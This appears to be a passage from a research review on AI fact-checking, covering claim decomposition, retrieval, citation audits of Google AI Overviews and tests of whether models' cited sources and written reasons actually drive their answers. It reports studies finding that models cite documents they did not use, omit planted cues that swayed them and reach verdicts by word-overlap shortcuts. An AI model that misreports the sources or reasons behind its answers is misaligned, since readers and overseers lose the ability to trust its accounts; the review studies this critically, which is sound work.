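Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a chatbot could prompt people to check its answers. Their 477 participants each asked one question of a health assistant that always replied with misinformation, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The assistant had four versions: one with no means of verification, one with only a warning icon, one with a button that people had to press before continuing, and one in which the button was optional.

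McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that the icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who pressed a button to verify the answer. Nearly half of those who had the button used it, far more than the share who click on sources in everyday searches. This is probably because the button was prominent and they were testing a new health product.

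The people who pressed the optional button may have been more suspicious to begin with, so the button may explain only part of their lower trust. And because every answer was false, any loss of trust counted as an improvement, even if the button simply made people doubt everything. To show that the button helps people tell true answers from false ones, an experiment would also need to include true answers, and people would have to keep trusting those.

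### When more trust is a gain

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding sources to a bare answer improved readers' decisions on both right and wrong answers, so it helps however often the model is right. Adding an explanation to an answer that already had sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong answers by 8.7. As with Nguyen and colleagues' highlights, the overall effect depends on the model's accuracy. The explanation helps only if the model is right more than 57% of the time (8.7 / (6.5 + 8.7)), which current models easily exceed on most simple factual questions.

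But some mistakes are more serious than others. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the same explanation is worth adding only if the model is right more than 93% of the time. These thresholds are illustrative and come from deliberately difficult questions, but they show why the same increase in trust could be welcome in a quiz app and harmful in an app that gives medical advice.

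These thresholds also leave out the effect of trust on checking. As Fok and Weld argue, it can be sensible not to check a model that is almost always right. But if the model later becomes less reliable, or the reader turns to a subject on which it is less accurate, the reader may not notice without opening the sources again.

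## Does writing out the evidence make the model's own verdict more accurate?

Readers who seldom open the sources depend on the model to get the verdict right. Searching for evidence often makes verdicts much more accurate. Writing out the reasoning improved accuracy greatly in some experiments and not at all in others, and splitting a claim into parts can make verdicts less accurate.

### The split, search and judge pipeline

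Suppose a system has to check this text: "The Hubble Space Telescope went into space in 1990. It orbits the Earth and takes its name from Edwin Hubble, who discovered Pluto." Many automated fact-checkers would go through five steps:

1. A language model splits the text into single facts. Here there are four: the launch date, the orbit, the origin of the name, and the discovery of Pluto.
2. The model rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone. "It orbits the Earth" becomes "The Hubble Space Telescope orbits the Earth".
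3. The system searches for documents about each fact.
4. A model judges whether the documents support the fact. The first three facts pass, but the last fails because Clyde Tombaugh discovered Pluto.
5. The system combines the results.

FActScore (Min et al., 2023) and SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) made this approach popular. Both grade long answers written by language models. FActScore checks the facts against a fixed source such as Wikipedia, while SAFE uses a search engine. FActScore's grade is the share of facts that the source supports, which for the Hubble text is 3 of the 4 facts, or 75%.

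A fact-checker that must return a single verdict needs a different rule. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) describes a system that calls a claim true only if every part is true, so the Hubble text counts as false.

The rewriting step matters because many sentences are unclear out of context. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found a fact-checking dataset that included the statement "This is not considered overpopulation", which nobody can check without knowing what "this" refers to.

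Language models are usually good at splitting text into separate facts. *VetScore* (2026), a system for grading answers to veterinary questions, examined 120 passages split by a model and found problems in 11. The model had slightly changed the meaning in five of these and left facts joined together in three. Correcting the splits changed the final scores very little.

### How errors build up along a chain

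If every step of a chain must hold, small error rates add up. Suppose a system judges each step correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent. The chance that it judges all n steps correctly is

pⁿ

With five steps at 95% each, this is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. With ten steps it is about 60%.

Requiring every part to be true also makes the system much more likely to reject a true claim than to accept a false one. A true claim with five parts passes only if the system judges all five correctly, so the system wrongly rejects 23% of such claims. If one of the five parts is false, the system accepts the claim only if it judges that part true and the other four correctly, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or about 4%.

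Independent sources for the same fact have the opposite effect. If three sources are each right 95% of the time and the system goes with the majority, it will be right about any one fact 99.3% of the time and about all five facts 96% of the time.

In practice, errors are rarely independent. Three news articles that copy one press release amount to a single source, and a model that misreads one document may misread the others in the same way. But shared errors do less damage to a chain than independent ones. If all the mistakes fell on the same few claims, a five-step chain could be right nearly 95% of the time.

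### When splitting a claim hurts

Checking a claim without splitting it into parts can also lead to errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that a system tended to accept a claim with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. Such a system could accept the whole Hubble text, including the false statement about Pluto, because the other three facts are accurate.

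But *Reasoning-CV* points out that a bad split of the claim can also lead to the wrong verdict, even if the system judges every part correctly. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that a fixed splitting rule may not suit both sentences with one fact and sentences with many.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tried to explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether splitting claims helps verify them. They split 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news into 1,169 smaller claims. Annotators judged each smaller claim and marked the smallest set of sentences from news articles needed to justify their judgement. A mid-sized model, Qwen3-14B, then judged the original rumours.

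Splitting a claim into smaller ones significantly improved the model's verdicts only when each smaller claim came with its own evidence. When the researchers repeated all the evidence after every smaller claim, splitting did not help and often made the verdicts worse. The same happened on two other datasets, one about COVID-19.

In the favourable condition, people had already identified the sentences that settled each point, which an automatic system has to do itself. Akhter and colleagues also found that wrong labels on the smaller claims did more damage than labels of "unverified", so a system that is unsure about one part should label it "unverified" instead of guessing.

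### Direct verdicts compared with reasoned verdicts

Three studies compared verdicts from the same model with and without written reasoning. Seo and colleagues trained a model to judge whether a document supports a statement, either immediately or after writing out its reasoning. *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) trained two copies of a very small model, one to give reasons before its verdict and one to give only a verdict. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) built a fact-checker with web search around a small model whose reasoning traces can be switched off.

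| Model | Measure | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to answer both ways (Seo and colleagues) | Macro F1 | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B, not trained for the task (Rao and colleagues) | Balanced accuracy | 55.7 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B, trained for the task (Rao and colleagues) | Balanced accuracy | 57.5 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-4B with web search (Putta and colleagues) | Accuracy | 54 | 75 |

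Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results. Balanced accuracy averages a model's accuracy on supported statements and its accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing scores about 50.

Seo and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison, because one model judged the same 1,590 statements with and without reasoning. Reasoning made little difference even on Hover, a dataset of statements that take several steps to check, where the model scored 84.3 with reasoning and 83.9 without.

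Training on written reasoning did seem to help. A copy of the model trained only to give direct verdicts scored 80.9, about three points less than the copy trained to give verdicts both with and without reasoning, even when neither wrote any reasons. The model may have learned something from the written reasoning that it could use without writing it out.

Rao and colleagues measured their 20-point gain against a version without reasons that was probably a poor baseline. AlignScore, an older and even smaller verifier that gives no explanation, scored 70.4 on the same test. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the version without reasons scored only 21.7. Because there were only two possible verdicts, reversing every one would have raised the score to about 78, well above the 64.7 of the version with reasons. A lack of reasoning would not normally make a model wrong so consistently, so the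 labels or the formatting of the model's answers may have been faulty.

MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter verifier that gives no explanation, scored exactly 50.0 on SciFact in Rao and colleagues' test but about 90 on Seo and colleagues' sample of the same dataset. The two tests used different measures and samples, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

MiniCheck shows how well a model can do without explaining its verdicts. Across all of Seo and colleagues' statements, it scored 81.2, the same as the much larger Qwen2.5 32B without worked examples in its prompt. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, scored 88.7 with examples. MiniCheck fell behind o1 mostly on statements that took several steps to check. On Hover, it scored 76.8 and o1 scored 87.9. However, after training on synthetic statements that required facts from several documents, Seo and colleagues' own small model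 closed almost two thirds of the Hover gap while still giving direct verdicts.

Small differences between verifiers mean little, because the datasets contain many errors. Of 1,749 statements that Seo and colleagues examined, at least 117 had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous. Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous statements moved MiniCheck from second to fifth place among nine models. Rao and colleagues tested their model on much of the same data without these corrections, so its 0.7-point lead over MiniCheck is not good evidence that it is better.

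Putta and colleagues' system wrote a structured report on each claim, with search results, summaries and a synthesis of the evidence, whether or not reasoning traces were on. It was 54% accurate with the structured report alone, and 75% accurate with free reasoning added at each stage. The test used only 100 claims, but the difference is too large to be mostly chance. Switching off reasoning lowered accuracy most when the model summarised the evidence or gave the final verdict, although the differences between stages could easily be chance.

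None of these studies compares a direct verdict, free reasoning and a structured chain using the same model and evidence, so it is still unclear whether the structure itself improves accuracy. Systems such as Entailer are a separate case because they calculate the verdict from the chain.

### How much of the gain comes from retrieval?

A system that searches for evidence and then writes it out may do better because of the search alone. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of reasoning and search using about 6,000 claims from PolitiFact. The models chose from the site's six ratings, which range from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

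Without web search, non-reasoning models had a macro F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1. The reasoning models that improved on this gained an average of 0.06, and one did worse. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the scores of Google's Gemini models, whose answers almost never included a link. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what models can do now.

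Much of GPT-4o's gain probably came from finding PolitiFact's verdict instead of working out its own. With search on, 46% of its responses linked to the PolitiFact article containing the claim's rating. DeVerna and colleagues also gave models summaries of PolitiFact articles, which raised GPT-4o's score to 0.90, but each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. They conclude that language models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by reasoning. Their experiment shows that models can find and copy an existing verdict, which is useful for repeated rumours, but not how well they would judge a new claim from raw evidence.

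Putta and colleagues dealt with this problem by using only pages published before the date of the claim, which also excluded the professional fact-check. Their system still scored 76.4% on 500 real claims, compared with 52.0% for the same model with no evidence. But the 52.0% comes from an earlier study, which may have used different prompts. With reasoning off, the system scored only 54% even with web search, so search may have helped this small model only when it also reasoned about what it found.

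Professional fact-checkers had refuted 61% of the claims, so a program that always answered "refuted" would have been right 61% of the time. The model did worse than that both in the test without evidence and in the test without reasoning.

*Verify-and-Edit* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether correcting the facts in a model's reasoning improves its answers. GPT-3 answered each question several times, writing out its reasoning each time. If most of the answers disagreed, the system looked up the facts in the best reasoning chain, corrected them and had the model answer again. In one example, the chain placed the footballer John Nyskohus at a Norwegian club, and the search found that he had played for Adelaide City. On a set of questions that each required several facts, accuracy rose from 27.7% to 33.6%. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but the experiment shows that retrieval can make answers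 more accurate than reasoning from memory alone.

Reasoning is less useful when the retrieved information is bad. In *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025), turning on reasoning raised accuracy by 10 points for one model and 13 for another when they had no extra information. With misleading information, reasoning either raised accuracy by only 2 or 3 points or lowered it. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested whether models discount sources with impossible statistics. Three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3-32B gave these sources almost as much weight as sources with valid statistics, whether or not they reasoned first.

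### Can reasoning help a model remember facts?

When a model has no documents, writing can still help it recall what it learned in training. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied this with factual questions, most of which needed only one fact. Answering a question differs from judging a claim, but both can depend on the model's memory.

Reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 20.6% to 27.9% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 56.9% on another. When researchers replaced each reasoning trace with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length, accuracy was 26.2% on the first set and 55.4% on the second, so meaningless text produced most of the improvement. One reason is that the model does more computation when it processes a longer text. A much shorter filler text helped less.

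The content of the traces also mattered, especially when the model had many attempts at each question. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. The researchers then switched reasoning off and gave the model the list without the answer, and it still answered correctly. Filler text of the same length did not help.

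But a model that recalls facts may also invent them. Gekhman and colleagues gave the same model access to web search and had it check the facts in each trace:

| Trace | Right answers, SimpleQA-Verified | Right answers, EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All checked facts correct | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| At least one false fact | 26.4% | 32.2% |

These gaps exaggerate the harm false facts do, because a hard question is more likely to produce both a false fact and a wrong answer. When the researchers compared traces for the same question, those with false facts still led to wrong answers more often, but the difference was smaller. Keeping only traces with correct facts would raise accuracy by about three points in each set, a modest gain for a lot of checking. The gain also doesn't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers.

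Reasoning that helps a model recall a fact may not be useful as an explanation. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that models do not use reasoning for recall as well as they could, and that rewarding correct answers in training improves this. It notes that the best text for recall is whatever helps the model retrieve the fact, which need not be logical or make sense to a person.

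### Right verdicts reached by other routes

Accuracy scores count a right verdict as fully correct even if the model's reasons are bad. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) compared models' reasoning with that of human experts on 84 false health claims. Each claim cited a real study but misrepresented it, and experts had published a review explaining what was wrong.

The researchers turned each explanation into a graph. The graph ran from the claim through the study's design and findings to a premise that exposed the error, and then to a named fallacy, such as hasty generalisation (drawing a broad conclusion from too little evidence). They then divided the graph into separate lines of reasoning, one for each fallacy. They counted a model's line of reasoning as a match if it named the same fallacy as the expert's and its other parts were similar in meaning to the expert's.

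| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims rejected from memory | 85% | 77% | 82% |
| Claims rejected with the full study supplied | 75% | 45% | 73% |
| Claims for which the reasoning matched the expert's | 32% | 8% | 15% |
| Lines of reasoning that matched or were otherwise sound | 82% | 87% | 80% |

Ghafoor and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is substantially worse than their verdict accuracy suggests. The low match rates are only weak evidence for this, because a false claim can have several faults. For example, the expert and the model both found a hasty generalisation in a claim about hydroxychloroquine. The model also objected that the claim left out relevant evidence, and the researchers accepted both points. Even the models agreed only moderately with one another about which fallacy a claim contained.

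The high rates of sound reasoning are also uncertain. The same three models that were tested judged whether the reasoning was relevant and sufficient. One of the researchers, who knew which model had written each explanation, rechecked the parts that had at first seemed unsupported by the study. After this recheck, the share of reasoning counted as supported was 12 to 32 percentage points higher, depending on the model.

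A more basic problem with the verdict scores is that every claim was false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. This also makes it hard to say why the models did better without the study. They may have remembered the published reviews, or the prompt used in that condition may have made them more inclined to reject claims. Reading the study may also have misled them, since each claim somewhat resembled its study's findings.

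Rao and colleagues' experiment has a clearer example of right verdicts reached for bad reasons. They trained another version of their model by rewarding it for correct verdicts and for writing its reasons in the required format, but not for the quality of those reasons. It scored 74.2, yet an inspection of its errors showed that it often accepted a claim just because it reused the document's wording. This shortcut works when true claims share more words with their documents than false claims do, but it fails on a claim that reverses cause and effect, because the words are still the same.

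A simple calculation shows how much a score can hide. Suppose a model reasons correctly about a share q of claims and guesses between "true" and "false" on the rest. Its accuracy will be

q + (1 − q) / 2

If a model guesses whenever it fails to reason correctly about a claim, and half its guesses are right, an accuracy of 80% means that it reasoned correctly about only 60% of the claims. If it uses a shortcut instead of guessing, and the shortcut always fails on the next set of claims, its accuracy will drop to 60%. Someone who reads the evidence chain may notice the bad reasoning before that happens, but only if the chain shows the reasons that produced the verdict.

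## Did the model use the sources it cites?

A cited source may not support the statement it is attached to, or it may support the statement but have played no part in producing it. Readers can detect the first problem by opening the source, although they seldom do. They can't detect the second, because the answer and citation look the same whether or not the model used the source. Audits of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, have found many unsupported statements. Experiments have also found models citing documents they did not rely on, but it is unclear how common this is in ordinary use.

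Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, drew this distinction for systems that retrieve documents and answer from them. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also causally influenced the statement. Suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document containing this fact. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from the document, but correct and unfaithful if the model answered from memory and then looked for a supporting document.

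A document can influence a statement without supporting it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that misreads a document and makes a false statement as a result. A search for the statement's causes would find the misread passage, even though a search for supporting sources would find nothing.

### How often the sources support the statements

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, submitted 55,393 trending searches to Google in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. They used a language model to split the overviews into single claims and compare each claim with the pages that the overview cited. They could check 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews:

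| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Supported, at least in general terms | 89.0% |
| Not mentioned in any cited page | 7.0% |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% |
| Cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |

The last three rows add up to the widely reported figure of 11%. This is a share of claims, though Popular Science described it as 11% of "results". An overview contained about 13 claims on average, and 58% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim.

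A claim may be true even if the cited sources don't support it. For example, one overview stated that readers could buy tickets for the Coachella festival on the website AXS, but none of the cited pages mentioned this.

The 11% may also be too high. Xu and colleagues did not collect pages from YouTube, Facebook and other social media sites, which the overviews often cited. If those pages supported all the contradicted or unmentioned claims in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts caused false alarms too, because the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers collected them. On the other hand, the researchers counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview supported it, even if the link beside the claim led to a different page.

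In a later audit, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result. They submitted 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check (95% confidence interval 45% to 69%). Factual claims with no citation made up 21% of all statements.

Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were harder and their checking program stricter, though the 56.7% already includes a correction for the program's errors. The subject does not explain the gap, since Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of health claims, but in only 74 overviews. The unit of counting may explain part of it. The health audit divided each overview into about seven statements instead of 13 claims, so one statement could contain several facts and fail because of any one of them. It also checked each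 statement against the pages cited for it, not every page in the overview.

The health audit also compared the overviews with grading criteria written by physicians. Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate or complete (ρ = 0.01). Overviews without citations scored 40.4%, about the same as the 39.2% for those with citations. One possible reason is that Google's model writes largely from memory and finds the citations afterwards. Another is that the cited pages may be out of date or incomplete, in which case following them closely would not help. Agnoli and colleagues observed only the finished overviews, so they could not tell these explanations apart. That would take an experiment that changes what the model reads.

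### The removal test

If a document led a model to make a statement, the statement should become less likely when the document is missing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure the effect as a drop in log-probability:

drop = log p(statement | question, all documents) − log p(statement | question, all documents except d)

To test a document d, the experimenter uses the model to calculate how probable the original statement is with and without d. The model doesn't need to write a new answer. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes the simplest version, leave-one-out, which removes each document in turn. With 20 documents this takes 21 calculations, one with all the documents present and one for each removal.

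Suppose that a model answers that a town's library reopened on 4 May and cites a local news article. The table gives invented probabilities for this statement and for the one about Berlin, with natural logarithms:

| Statement | What the experimenter removes | Probability before | Probability after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The library reopened on 4 May | The only article that gives the date | 0.90 | 0.02 | 3.81 |
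| The library reopened on 4 May | One of two articles that give the date | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| The capital of Germany is Berlin | The only document that names the capital | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

In one of their analyses, Cohen-Wang and colleagues count a source as relevant if removing it changes the probability by at least a factor of two (a drop of about 0.69 in log-probability). Only the first row meets this threshold. When two articles give the date, removing either one has almost no effect because the model can use the other. An experimenter can deal with this by removing both. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method removes many random combinations of sources for a similar reason.

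The Berlin case is harder because the model would have given the same answer from memory. Removing the document therefore changes almost nothing, even if the model did take its answer from it. A large drop is good evidence that a document mattered, but a small drop doesn't show that the model ignored it. This is a serious problem in fact-checking, because many popular claims concern facts that a model has already learned.

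*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a question about pandas, a software library. A passage from the manual that correctly says a command works in version 1 can get an attribution score near zero because the information is already in the model's memory. The paper also compares how four scoring methods ranked passages before and after further training, which can add the same information to the model's memory. For one small model, Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical.

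Trinh and colleagues consider this inconsistency a fault because the passages support the answer just as well after the training. But if the model has started to answer from memory, the passages have less influence, and a test of influence should give them lower scores. The low agreement is a problem mainly for someone who wants the scores to identify supporting evidence.

Leaving out questions that the model can answer without documents is one way to avoid this blind spot. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz, 2026) did this with an agent that looks up facts in a network of linked entries. The agent answered 76% of the remaining 25 questions correctly. When the researchers removed the entries it had cited and ran it again, accuracy fell to 36%. Removing the same number of other entries at random did not lower accuracy (84%), so the agent's answers depended on the cited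 evidence.

However, the agent cited only two of the about 12 entries it looked at per question. With only the cited entries available, its accuracy was 68%. The same restriction lowered the accuracy of two versions with stricter citation rules from 80% to 28% and from 72% to 24%. Some uncited entries may have contained evidence, while others may only have helped the agent find the cited ones.

*ProvenAI* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality and cited exactly the two documents it should have. Removing one of them had little effect, yet removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the set of citations. The weak effect of the cited document may be another example of the blind spot, since a model could easily identify a well-known director as American without it.

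### Changing a fact in the documents

An experimenter can also alter a document to contradict the model's memory. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a number, typically a year, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. They concluded that the model had used the passages if it gave the false number, and its memory if it gave the original.

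When researchers changed the year of the first iPhone to 1967 in the source passages, a model answered that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. But when they changed a date for the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the same model still answered that the empire began in 1037, and cited two passages that no longer contained that date.

By this test, six open models with up to 15 billion parameters answered from memory between 1.2% and 15.7% of the time. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as when they followed the passages. A reader therefore could not tell from the presence of a citation whether an answer came from the passages or from memory.

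The rate depends on how implausible the false date is. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the date was wrong by two to five years and 16.3% when it was wrong by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is good judgement, so the lower figure is the better estimate. In about a quarter of all cases, the largest Qwen model did something more useful, reporting the false date but also objecting that the source seemed to be wrong.

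The test also can't show whether the model used the original passages or its memory when the two agreed. Without any documents, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right number for 220 of the claims, so it may not have needed the passages for those. It still followed the altered passages for 191 of the 220, which shows only that it usually follows a document that contradicts its memory.

Abbas and colleagues then tested whether other methods could identify the answers that came from memory. They measured success with AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Leave-one-out scores reached an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67, and programs that check whether a passage supports a statement did about as well as guessing. The researchers argue that such checks are bound to fail, because a model that answers from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer.

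That argument is sound for ordinary use, but it doesn't explain this result. The researchers had removed the original number from every passage, so no passage supported the answers that came from memory. A checker that detected the changed number would have caught nearly all of those answers. The experiment mainly exposes a weakness in the checking programs, which seem to have missed a wrong date when the passage was on the right subject.

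### What the 57% figure measures

Wallat and colleagues are often cited for the finding that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful. They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model answered a question using five retrieved documents and cited them.
2. The researchers took a short phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens (words or parts of words), and added it to the end of another document.
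3. The model answered the same question again.
4. The researchers checked whether it now cited the altered document.

The test assumed that a model should not cite a document just because someone has pasted a few words into it. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but had not cited it, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These figures exclude the 30% to 37% of cases in which the original phrase did not reappear in the new answer.

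The model was misled by a planted phrase 57% of the time under the most effective of three conditions. The abstract describes this figure as a share of citations, but it doesn't measure how many of the model's normal citations were unfaithful. The test also doesn't show that the answers came from memory. The model could have taken an answer from the right document and then attached the wrong citation. That citation would still misreport the source, but the model would not have answered from memory and then looked for support.

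### A repeat with a control

The original experiment did not measure how often the model would have cited the same document without the planted phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured this rate and subtracted it from the rate with the phrase. They used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and planted four consecutive words from its answer.

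In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of an episode of a Batman television series, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still available.

The control made the biggest difference for documents that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. The researchers selected these documents because the model had cited them, so the citation rate without the planted words was 100%. After planting, the model cited them somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases. The rate was 11% to 20% when the researchers counted only citations attached to the planted statement.

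The control rate was zero for relevant but uncited documents, because removing the planted words restored the original input and the model repeated its original answer, which did not cite the document. The control therefore can't explain why the rates were so much lower than 57%. Command R+ could cite several documents for one phrase, whereas Khan and Bhuyan allowed one citation per sentence, so the altered document had to displace the original one. They also used a different model and kept cases in which the planted words did not reappear.

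The tests used four sets of questions, three based on Wikipedia (NQ, QAMPARI and HAGRID) and one on other web pages (RAGTruth). The table gives the share of citations that moved to the altered document. The three search agents are versions of the same Qwen model. Their developers trained them to search for information, mainly by rewarding correct final answers.

| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
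|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results for the original model as about one unfaithful citation in seven. That is accurate for NQ and HAGRID, but the rate is one in eleven for QAMPARI and about one in eight for the three sets together. A citation that stays in place may also be unfaithful, so these rates measure how easily planted words mislead the model, not how many of its everyday citations are unfaithful. The researchers also acknowledge that the planted words really were in the altered document, so a model that cited it may have been following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this was a reasonable reading.

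None of the search agents was significantly better than the original model, and R-Search was significantly worse on RAGTruth. This is unsurprising because their training did not reward accurate citations. A later section covers rewards for faithful reasoning.

The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, which is half the original rate on NQ and more than the whole rate on RAGTruth. It is therefore good evidence against a very large improvement, but it could have missed a moderate one. The researchers also gave every model the same five passages, so the agents could not search as they had learned to. They might cite more faithfully when they choose their own sources.

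### The parts of a model that produce a citation

All these tests infer a document's role from the model's output. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) instead examined the internal parts of an 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including its attention heads, which carry information between words, and its MLP layers, which process the information at each word.

Each question was about a single fact, such as the capital of Uganda. The model answered it once with a document that gave the fact and once with an unrelated document of similar form. The researchers then copied the internal activity of one component from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. They measured how this changed the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence with a full stop:

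score = (patched − unrelated) / (relevant − unrelated)

Suppose the preference for a citation is +4 with the relevant document and −6 with the unrelated one, a difference of 10. If copying one component into the second run raises the preference from −6 to −4, that component restores 2 of those 10 points, so its score is 0.2.

No single component controlled the decision to cite, which seems to require several components working together. The process seems to start in the earliest layer, which marks a name such as "Uganda" in the document. When the name appears again in the question, the model's internal activity at that point indicates that the document mentioned it. Many attention heads and layers in the middle of the model pass this information on, and later ones raise the probability of the citation bracket. Disrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the effect, but restoring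 a single head typically brought back only 10% to 30%.

The researchers confirmed the components' role by making them stronger or weaker. Strengthening one group by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and had little effect on the answers. Reducing another group to 60% of its normal strength removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. Strengthening the same components also helped on harder questions that needed several documents, but the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents rose only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

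van Dort and Heuss conclude that citations depend heavily on shallow cues such as matching names, and that the model may decide whether to cite in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. The interventions give some support to this, because they changed the citations without changing most of the answers. So does the finding that the model's activity at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences on the citation. A tendency to match words would also help explain why planted phrases attract citations.

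But the researchers did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap or whether any particular citation was faithful. Their materials also make it hard to tell a shallow cue from a sensible one. The relevant document named Uganda and the unrelated one did not, so a matching name always meant that the document contained the answer. A better test would include documents that mention Uganda but not its capital. If the model cited those documents for its answer, that would be much stronger evidence that it matches names without using what the documents say.

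## Do a model's written reasons drive its verdict?

A model's written reasons sometimes drive its verdict, mostly when the model could not easily reach the verdict without them. On easy questions, the answer often stays the same whatever the written reasons contain. Models also leave out things that influenced them, and when they are unsure of a fact, some state it differently depending on how the question is worded. Measured rates of faithfulness depend so much on the test that no single figure describes a model.

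Researchers have five main ways to test whether a model's written reasons drive its verdict. They can plant a cue in the prompt, alter the reasoning, reverse the question, remove a fact from the model's memory, or trace the computation inside the model.

### Planting a cue

If a cue changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention the cue. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) applied an early version of this test to small models that judged whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the first sentence described a man in a black suit playing an instrument. A model judged that this neither entailed nor contradicted "A tall person in a suit", and explained that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model changed its verdict to "contradiction".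 The new verdict was reasonable because the suit is black, but the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention the colour.

For 31% to 37% of examples in this task, depending on the model, the researchers found an insertion that changed the verdict but did not appear in the explanation. They tried many insertions per example, so these figures don't measure how often explanations fail in normal use.

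Turpin and colleagues (2023) applied the method to modern language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), they added text to the prompt that favoured a particular answer. The models' answers shifted towards that answer, but their written reasoning did not mention the added text. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) then tested reasoning models on cases where a hint had changed the model's answer to the hinted one. The models mentioned relying on the hint less than 20% of the time, according to Jia and Mu (2026) in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*.

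*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) describes a version in which the cue was a black square. The prompt began with easy questions that had a square beside each right option, followed by an exam question with a square beside an option that could be wrong. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the non-reasoning models, switched to the marked option, it acknowledged the square only 3% of the time, compared with 17% for a Qwen reasoning model, 25% for DeepSeek's and 35% for Google's Gemini.

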